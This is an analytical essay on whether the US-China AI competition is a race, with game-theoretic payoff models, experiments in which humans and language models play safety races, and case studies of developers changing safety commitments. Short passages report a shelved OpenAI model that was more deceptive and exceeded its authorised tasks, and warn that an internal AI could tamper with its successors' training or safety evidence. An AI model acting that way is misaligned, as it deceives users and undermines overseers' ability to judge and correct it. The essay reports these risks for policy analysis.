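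Werner describes how rivalry might speed up AI development. American companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will gain an irreversible advantage. If Chinese leaders believe this, they must try to catch up, and their efforts then appear to confirm the American warnings. The missile gap shows that a government can rush because it greatly overestimates a rival's programme.

Many of the people who promote the idea of a race benefit from it. Werner argues that the idea helps AI companies win public support for infrastructure and avoid unwelcome regulation, and gives investors in military technology a larger market. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it would gain commercially from chip controls. Karpf similarly notes that the call for pacing came from the company that was then winning. Nvidia, however,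 has an interest in playing the danger down, because it would profit from selling more chips to China. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show that the claims are false.

There is strong evidence that both governments treat AI as strategic. They have restricted exports, raised the subject at summits and spent tens of billions of dollars on chips. The evidence that both are racing for superintelligence is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues, who favour more cooperation, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on" such a race. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the idea that whoever reaches AGI first will win comes mainly from American policymakers and think tanks.

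Spending figures support the same conclusion. China's $47.5 billion chip fund will last several years, while the five largest American technology firms spent more than eight times that amount on capital investment in 2025 alone. The comparison is incomplete because Chinese companies and local governments also invest. A shortage of chips also limits what they can buy, so China could be trying hard and still spend much less. Its intentions could change quickly if its leaders came to believe that American companies were close to automating AI research.

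Bauschard adds that it is unclear what leading means. The United States might have the best model while China puts AI into more factories, vehicles and drones. A small advantage on benchmarks would not let either country dominate the other, especially if it disappeared with the next release, but a large advantage in cyberattacks might. The case for racing is therefore stronger for specific military abilities than for a general lead of a few months.

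### Where the Cold War comparison fails

Private companies develop frontier AI, mostly to sell it, whereas governments ordered and owned the missiles of the Cold War. These companies would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry, so ending the rivalry between the two states would remove one reason for speed but leave the commercial ones. Companies can also resist their governments or seek government protection. Liu Shaoshan, another of the researchers quoted by the Global Times, said that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

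The same model can write advertising copy and help plan an attack, which makes it much harder to check compliance with limits on AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors would have to look into a country's commercial secrets as well as its military ones.

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time may be a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but both governments have been moving towards more secrecy.

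A lead in AI also doesn't last as long as a lead in missiles did, because AI is easier to copy. Developers can use a rival's published methods, distil its model or steal its weights. If an advantage lasts only months, there is less to gain from taking risks to get it. The exception would be AI that could disarm the other side's nuclear forces or improve itself so fast that the leader pulls away. James Fearon, also in the collection, doubts that even AGI could disarm a country's nuclear forces, since the country could respond with decoys and other countermeasures. But leaders might still act out of fear that it could.

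The American and Chinese economies are closely linked, whereas the American and Soviet economies had little to do with each other. China supplies metals that chipmakers need, and both countries depend on Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Each can therefore hurt the other without using force, which gives them something to bargain with. Because of this dependence on Taiwan, a war over the island could slow AI everywhere more than any agreement would. Bauschard cites a warning that China might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI.

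An AI that escaped human control could be as dangerous to the country that built it as to its rival. A nuclear weapon could explode by accident, but it could not resist its owner. Rendall and colleagues list loss of control as the third danger of a race, after being overtaken and starting a war, and consider it the only new one. It gives each government a reason to be careful even if the other is not. Thorbecke thinks the Chinese Communist Party has a particularly strong reason because it is so concerned with keeping control. But a government won't slow down because of this danger unless it believes in it, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence.

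## Is the race between states a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence argue that it must, even if both countries would be safer holding back, because China would get there first if America held back alone. They are describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if it trusted the other not to. Critics answer that the contest is closer to a stag hunt, in which that trust would be enough for both to hold back. Which is right depends mainly on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be compared with losing the race.

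### One table, three games

Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to race or hold back. A state's payoff is 100 if it wins and −300 if the other wins, because it would lose more by being dominated than gain by dominating. If there is a disaster, the payoff is −900 for each of them, whoever causes it.

If one state races alone, it causes a disaster with probability *p* and otherwise wins. If both race, a disaster is twice as likely, because either project could cause it, and each state has an even chance of winning if there is none. If neither races, both get 0. A state's expected payoffs are then:

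- racing alone: 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*
- holding back while the other races: −300(1 − *p*) − 900*p*
- both racing: −100(1 − 2*p*) − 1,800*p*

(The −100 is the average of winning 100 and losing 300.)

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 15% | *p* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | +50 | −50 | −150 |
| It holds back, the other races | −330 | −390 | −450 |
| Both race | −180 | −340 | −500 |
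| **Kind of game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Holding back is always best |

At 5%, a state gains 50 by racing if the other holds back, and cuts its loss from 330 to 180 if the other races. Both therefore race and expect to lose 180 each, when each would have had 0 if both had held back.

At 15%, a state that races alone loses 50, so neither state has a reason to break a mutual pause. But if one races, the other does better by racing too. At 25%, a second project would add so much danger that a state does better to hold back even if the other races.

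The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster reaches 10%, and at 20% holding back becomes the best choice whatever the other side does. The first threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*) and the second is (*W* + *L*)/(2(*W* + *D*)), where *W* is the value of the prize, *L* the loss if the other side wins and *D* the harm from a disaster.

The formula for the 10% boundary doesn't contain *L*, the harm from losing. A state that expects its rival to hold back doesn't expect to lose, so only the hope of winning would tempt it to break the agreement. Fear of losing therefore can't by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make mutual racing harder to escape in a stag hunt. If *L* were 500 instead of 300, mutual racing would remain an equilibrium until the risk reached 30%.

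The stag hunt also covers very different situations. At a risk of 12%, a state should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that the other will. At 15% it needs to be 50% sure, and at 18% only 20% sure.

### Where the published models fit

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, arrives at the same *W*/(*W* + *D*) rule. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk of disaster reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The essay assumes that a second racer adds no danger, since only the winner's AI matters. Racing is then the better reply to racing unless disaster is certain, so restraint always depends on each side trusting the other to hold back too.

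Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, consider a narrower choice. One of two countries is sure to build AGI, and each decides only whether to speed up by doing less to reduce the risks. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from one-half to 1 − *x*. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and if either country speeds up, both bear an expected cost of *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

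(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and speeding up raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The extra 20 points are worth 16. If a disaster costs 900, the prisoner's dilemma ends once speeding up adds about 1.8% to the chance of one. The boundary is so low because speeding up buys only somewhat better odds, and because second place is still worth having.

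Abraham and colleagues also let AGI arrive at an unknown date, so what the countries earn in the meantime matters. Suppose *c* is 10, which leaves a net gain of 6 from speeding up. If each country sticks to its choice and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, mutual restraint lasts if slower development earns at least 0.7 a year more than speeding up alone. If the chance is 50%, slower development must earn at least 6 a year more. On this model, an agreement gets harder to keep as AGI gets closer.

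In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence were that powerful, a rival that saw the project coming might attack the data centres before it was finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic. Whoever controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

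They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, and give an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even a 12% chance that the other will.

Their conclusion is less secure than the example suggests, because a decisive advantage would also make the prize larger. Suppose the advantage raised the risk in the table above from 5% to 15% but doubled the prize to 200. The states would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, which would now last until the risk reached 18%.

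Katzke and Futerman also describe how a state could rationally build superintelligence while knowing the system might kill everyone. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, building is the safer choice. If it thought China was only 5% likely to go ahead, it would hold back.

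### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, look for the conditions under which a moratorium would serve each state's own interests. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in their model, and pausing carries none. A state that pauses can still win, though it is less likely to. The cost of a catastrophe is a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these boundaries:

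| | Both race if a catastrophe costs less than | Pausing is always best if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but the technology is twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two boundaries, the states are in a stag hunt. Greater uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because it reduces how much cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning.

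A mutual pause becomes harder to sustain as one state's lead grows. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both states made the same choice. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the leader still wins 82% of the time, so it is content to pause. But racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18%, so the laggard will keep racing unless the harm from a catastrophe is at least 3.9 times the value of the prize. When the states are evenly matched, 1.6 times is enough for a mutual pause to hold. A moratorium therefore has to satisfy the state that is behind.

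Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters from experts, opinion polls, and the safety summits and institutes that followed, most of them from 2023 and 2024. But public alarm may not change the mind of the person who decides. Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026.

### Acting early for fear of being second

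Restraint is harder once both states are close to deploying AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, models this stage. AGI is worth *V* to the state that deploys it first, which pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system works as intended, and otherwise both states suffer a disaster costing *D*. If the other state gets nothing from a success, the expected payoffs are

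deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

coming second: −(1 − π)*D*.

The disaster term cancels out, so a state deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/π. But it expects a loss until *V* reaches (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region".

Suppose deployment has a cost of 10, a disaster would do 200 of harm to each state, and the system has an 80% chance of working. A state will deploy if AGI is worth more than 12.5, although it expects a net loss if AGI is worth less than 62.5. If AGI is worth 40, the state that deploys first expects −18 and the other expects −40. If both states first did enough safety research to raise the chance of success to 95%, their payoffs would be +18 and −10. Both would be better off waiting, but neither waits because each expects the other to go first.

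A disaster twice as large would only extend the suicide region, from 62.5 to 112.5. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters would not serve as effective warnings. But the formula depends on the probability of success, though not on the size of the disaster. An accident that convinced both states that success was only 40% likely would double the value at which they deploy, from 12.5 to 25.

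A state has more reason to deploy first if it distrusts its rival's safety work. Suppose it gives its own system an 80% chance of working and its rival's 70%. With the harm from a disaster set at 200, deploying first reduces the expected harm by 10% of 200, or 20. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would go first even if AGI were worth nothing. In this case, a larger potential disaster makes the state *more* eager to deploy. Companies that say "better us than them" are reasoning the same way.

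All of this depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys at once. Tan accepts that this is the main difference from the RAND model, which describes countries that have not yet started to race. If one state could persuade the other to wait by waiting itself, the disaster would no longer cancel out when a state compares waiting with deploying.

### A laggard with one chance left

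The Soviet missile programme fitted Stafford and colleagues' model of desperate laggards fairly well. The model also implies that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

Suppose a laggard values winning at 100, losing at −300 and a disaster at −900, and is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys an unfinished system, it has a 50% chance of winning, a 20% chance of a disaster and a 30% chance of losing because the system fails harmlessly. Deploying is worth −220 on average, which is better than −300, so the laggard deploys. If losing were worth only −150, deploying would be worth −175 and the laggard would wait. It would also wait if losing were still worth −300 but the system had a 20% chance of winning and a 60% chance of failing harmlessly, because deploying would then be worth −340.

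If a hostile and fairly capable laggard catches up, the danger to both states falls because the laggard has less reason to gamble desperately. Catching up makes the race more dangerous if the laggard is weaker or less hostile. This complicates the argument for using export controls to hold China back. A wider lead may give American developers more time, but it is safest if China is either too far behind to gamble or not very afraid of losing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider the opposite approach, in which the leader shares technology with a laggard that shows restraint.

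Stafford and colleagues also find that making a risky technology safer can backfire, because states become more willing to use it. The game in the table at the start of this section can produce the same effect. At a risk of 25% per project, neither state races and there is no disaster. If safety research cuts the risk to 8%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, both states race, and the chance of disaster is 16%. Further research would reduce that chance again. This effect matters only if danger was keeping the states from racing. If they would have raced anyway, safer technology lowers the chance of disaster.

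### The case for racing

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, so a state that falls a few months behind might never catch up. He argues that treaties would be "extremely unstable", because governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also understand how much they could gain by breaking an agreement.

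Growing alarm about AI may not produce cooperation. A government that becomes convinced of AI's power may raise its estimates of both the danger and the prize, and the table gives no clear prediction when both rise.

The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeded. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. The essay argues that this figure is right only if the harm from a disaster is no greater than the benefit of winning, which few people believe.

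That reply shows that restraint can be an equilibrium, but not that a state should trust its rival. If the risk in the table is 12%, a state that is only 70% sure of its rival's restraint would be right to race. Ash could therefore be wrong that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and still right that a state should race.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives three more arguments for racing before criticising it. Safe AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so getting it sooner is better. Slowing AI development could also slow safety research, if Anthropic is right that this research needs frontier models, which might eventually help with the work. And if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow into a decisive one.

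A milder position is to get ahead so as to have time to be careful. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, the think tank IFP recommends extending the American lead for this purpose while preparing for possible cooperation with other countries.

### The reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs one at a time.

| | The case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
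|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual racing is worth less to both states because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including war, misuse and loss of control. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. This is a good answer to the claim that safety research needs frontier AI, because even if researchers need advanced systems, they also need time to study them.

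They assign a lower value to racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. To dominate its rival, a country might need to be many generations of AI ahead. The rival could meanwhile steal or copy its models, or sabotage its data centres. A runaway acceleration in AI research might create a large enough lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

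Even with these changes, holding back is never the better choice. In the last column, racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the other side races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which the table doesn't reflect. If racing alone were worth even slightly less than 3, the game would be a stag hunt.

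Their case therefore depends heavily on the further argument that a state's choice affects what its rival does. If America races, China has more reason to fear an American victory and less reason to believe that restraint is possible. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they thought in 2025 that America, by racing to beat China, might prompt China to start racing.

States could also try to stop each other. Hendrycks and others propose that each state threaten to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but could lead to war and would work less well once developers no longer needed huge data centres. Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's basic model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. The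 possibility of "wonder weapons" or a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse, while dangers that threaten both countries could make cooperation possible.

### Different inputs and different beliefs

Much of this disagreement is about the numbers in the table. Suppose the risk per project is 7%. Someone who accepts the original prize of 100 and loss of 300 sees a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks that leads in AI are short-lived, and that the prize and loss should both be 70% smaller, sees a game in which holding back is always best, because the boundaries fall from 10% and 20% to about 3% and 6.5%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has more influence on who wins.

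Experts also disagree about the risk. Roussel and colleagues justify their 15% by citing a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk reaches 10%. The researchers would then be divided fairly evenly over which game the states are playing, although the survey didn't ask specifically about the risk from a race.

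The outcome depends on what the leaders of the two states believe about the risk. Suppose American leaders think it is 5% and Chinese leaders think it is 15%. America races whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but it races too because it knows America will. One government that dismisses the danger is enough to start a race between them, though if Chinese leaders put the risk at 25%, they would hold back and America would race alone.

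Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and that each knows the other sees them. They accept that real governments may not, and stress that cooperation needs both common knowledge of the dangers and a way to check what the other side is doing. Suppose both governments put the risk at 15%, but each thinks the other puts it at 5%. Each then expects the other to race, so both race and expect to lose 340, even though both would have preferred to hold back.

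## Have developers cut safety when competition pressed them?

Race models predict that a player who expects a rival to cut safety will often cut it too. Researchers have tested this by having people and language models play simplified AI races. Companies' record of promises, launches and delays is more direct evidence, but it is harder to interpret because a company that weakens a safety rule under competitive pressure usually has other reasons too.

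### A race played for points

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares how seven language models and human players acted in a game about a race between two AI companies. The human data come from an online experiment that 340 people completed, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026).

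In each round, both players choose a move without seeing the other's choice. A safe move takes a player's company forward one step, and an unsafe move takes it one and a half. The safe move also earns 1.4 points less than the unsafe one, whatever the rival does. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and if the players are tied, they split the points.

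Only the winner, or both players if they tie, can lose everything, including the points earned along the way. The loser keeps what it has earned. A winner who made only unsafe moves faces the maximum risk, which is 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the race. A winner who made unsafe moves half the time faces half that risk.

These rules imply the following expected scores for a player in a nine-round race.

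| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival that is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

The smallest lead decides the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so a player who makes a single unsafe move against a careful rival wins the whole prize instead of half of it, at little risk. When the maximum risk is 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so an unsafe move is hardly a mistake at that level of risk.

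People chose the unsafe move 56% of the time in the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected people who accept risky gambles to make more unsafe moves, but those people did not. After seeing the first results, the researchers added a treatment with a maximum risk of 10%, and found that people were somewhat more careful at 60% and 90% than at 10%.

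These differences are much smaller than theory predicts. In a model where players gradually copy whichever strategies score best, the share of unsafe moves falls from 98% when the maximum risk is 60% to 2% when it is 90%.

The rival's previous move mattered more. The odds that a player would make an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. For example, a player with a 45% chance of making an unsafe move after the rival's safe move would have a 66% chance after an unsafe one. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis, and they warn against reading it as proof of cause and effect, since each move depends on everything before it.

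The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just made safe moves, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of that player making an unsafe move. But this result is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. For players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, the estimated odds of another rose with their lead.

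### Seven models in the same race

Some of the language models were far more careful than people, and others were far less careful. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The models responded differently to risk, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. According to the table above, this is roughly the pattern that leaves both players best off. Gemini 3 Flash acted unsafely 100% of the time at the lowest risk and 54% at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% at every risk level.

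These rates shouldn't be treated as a measure of how safe each model is. Among the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of unsafe moves by between 51 and 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven may have done better, but a legal move doesn't prove that a model understood its position.

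Neither experiment can show how much competition adds to recklessness, because every player had a rival. Pham and colleagues came closest to testing this when they ran races with three, four and five players, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these small differences may not be due to competition.

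The game also leaves out harm to outsiders. A reckless winner can ruin only itself, which should, if anything, make players more careful than real developers.

### Role-played races

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, a team decides how to use its researchers and takes up to two other actions, such as recruiting staff, spying or proposing a treaty. The game ends when somebody develops AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Whether that AI is safe depends partly on the teams' earlier work and partly on a roll of the dice.

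*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A race between the companies nearly always developed. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Near the end of the game, they either ignored it until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the final system a chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

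Many of these players knew the dangers well. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. In almost every game some team pushed for safety, and games went better when teams coordinated or paused before reaching the most advanced systems. But agreements to slow down were rare, and teams often broke them in secret.

Nobody waited, but the game's design discourages waiting. A team that waits on the final turn has no later turn in which to benefit. Teams also have no customers who might leave after an accident or engineers who might resign. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, and they made progress faster than they expected it to be in reality.

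The evidence also relies partly on the memories of the three facilitators who supplied it, because they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-written the paper. The games can show how people who care about safety persuade themselves to deploy, but not how often a real company would do the same.

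### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework from any company for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training or deploying more capable models until they were.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes that promise. It separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop a capable state from stealing a model has moved to its recommendations for the industry.

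Anthropic also dropped an earlier threshold, which a model would have reached when it could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The company would then have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic's own statements are direct evidence that competition played a part. The policy describes a "collective action problem" in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused while others carried on. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

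But Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, because it expected to face that choice later.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its post announcing the change. Its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later models, citing a RAND report that describes the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

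The old rule may also have encouraged Anthropic to fool itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that admitting a crossing could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

These are good reasons to redraw the thresholds, but they don't fully explain why the company had to drop its promise to pause. A company makes such a promise for cases where it can't build the safeguards in time. The argument that pausing would do more harm than good depends on what competitors would do during the pause.

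An appendix to the policy supports this reading. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic would have no reason to make these promises depend on rivals if cost or bad drafting were the whole problem.

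Neither condition is easy to meet while leads are short and developers keep unreleased work secret. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still listed the appendix.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. Williams and Freund note that since October 2024 a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Many others had taken the promise as binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

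Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Williams and Freund became more positive about the change because they prefer an honest, weaker rule to one the company wouldn't follow. They worry most that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

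Anthropic's change is the clearest case of a frontier developer weakening a safety commitment because of competition. It is much weaker evidence that the company has made its current models less safe. The test will come when Anthropic has a model that its old rule would have required it to hold back.

### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, has a similar condition. A revision in April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

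The rule explicitly refers to competition, but permitting a developer to weaken safeguards doesn't show that it has done so. There is also an argument for the rule that doesn't depend on profit. If anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous help with a weapon, blocking the same help in a second model protects fewer people than it otherwise would.

The least careful developer then influences everyone else's standard, as in Polborn's model. A company that promises only to stay safer than its worst rival could lower its safeguards a long way and still keep its promise. How far it lowered them would depend on its own judgement of the overall risk, and it would then have a commercial reason to judge that risk to be small.

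### Less time for testing

The most direct accusation against OpenAI came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had given staff and outside testers only days to assess some of its latest models, compared with months previously. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

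The complaint has some first-hand support. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model that month, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably have revealed greater capabilities.

This case looks most like the behaviour in the race models, but both accounts could be true. Automation lets a company run more tests in less time, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. It helps less with flaws that nobody has thought to test for, which people may find only by using a model for weeks. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing which tests OpenAI dropped and whether it later found problems that a longer test would have caught. The evidence that competition was the cause comes mainly from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

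### Models used inside the company

A developer can also take risks before it releases anything. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic warns that developers need to account for internal tools that are less restricted than their products. Staff may therefore use a powerful model without the safeguards that customers would have. An AI system with wide access inside the company could also interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

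Competition gives developers a reason to accept this. A company that immediately starts using a new model for research gains weeks or months over one that finishes the safeguards first. However, researchers also need unrestricted models to study dangerous behaviour, and a filter meant to stop strangers from building weapons may be unnecessary for most employees. Anthropic's warning doesn't show which reason matters more.

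Anthropic's reporting has become stricter on this point. Its new risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, as well as other internal models that add significantly to the risks from its public models. Williams and Freund consider this a real improvement, although Anthropic still largely judges itself.

### OpenAI shelves a model

The best evidence on the other side is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, confirmed the reason. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised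 tasks.

This risked losing customers, who could easily turn to Anthropic or Google. No team in Intelligence Rising did the same, though the teams there were deciding about a far more powerful system. The simple theory that competition always makes developers release too early can't explain it.

Still, OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. An agent that deceives its user or goes beyond its instructions is a bad product, especially if it can send emails and spend money. The decision may therefore show that developers invest in safety that customers notice. It would be stronger evidence of restraint if customers would never have seen the flaw.

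OpenAI's customers also waited only about a month longer for an upgrade, because the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it expected to have a better model soon, it had less to lose by shelving this one. But in September it probably couldn't be sure of having one, and in November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

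### Other releases held back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was much better than its predecessors at hacking software. The organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

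Anthropic had good evidence of danger. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was less clear how much better it was at finding them. But that lead also meant Anthropic had less to lose by waiting, so this case fits the race models better than it first appears to. A shortage of computing power could have made a limited release attractive, and limiting the release was good publicity for the model's abilities.

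Anthropic's precautions against biological weapons are harder to explain in these ways. In May 2025 it switched on stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers, although it wasn't certain that its models had reached the threshold that required them. The filters don't make the product better for most customers. Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop them, and describes the cost to the company as reasonable.

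Competitors copied some of this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so since. Some competitors have also introduced similar filters. This supports Amodei's "race to the top" argument, but copying a framework is easier than keeping to it when it becomes expensive.

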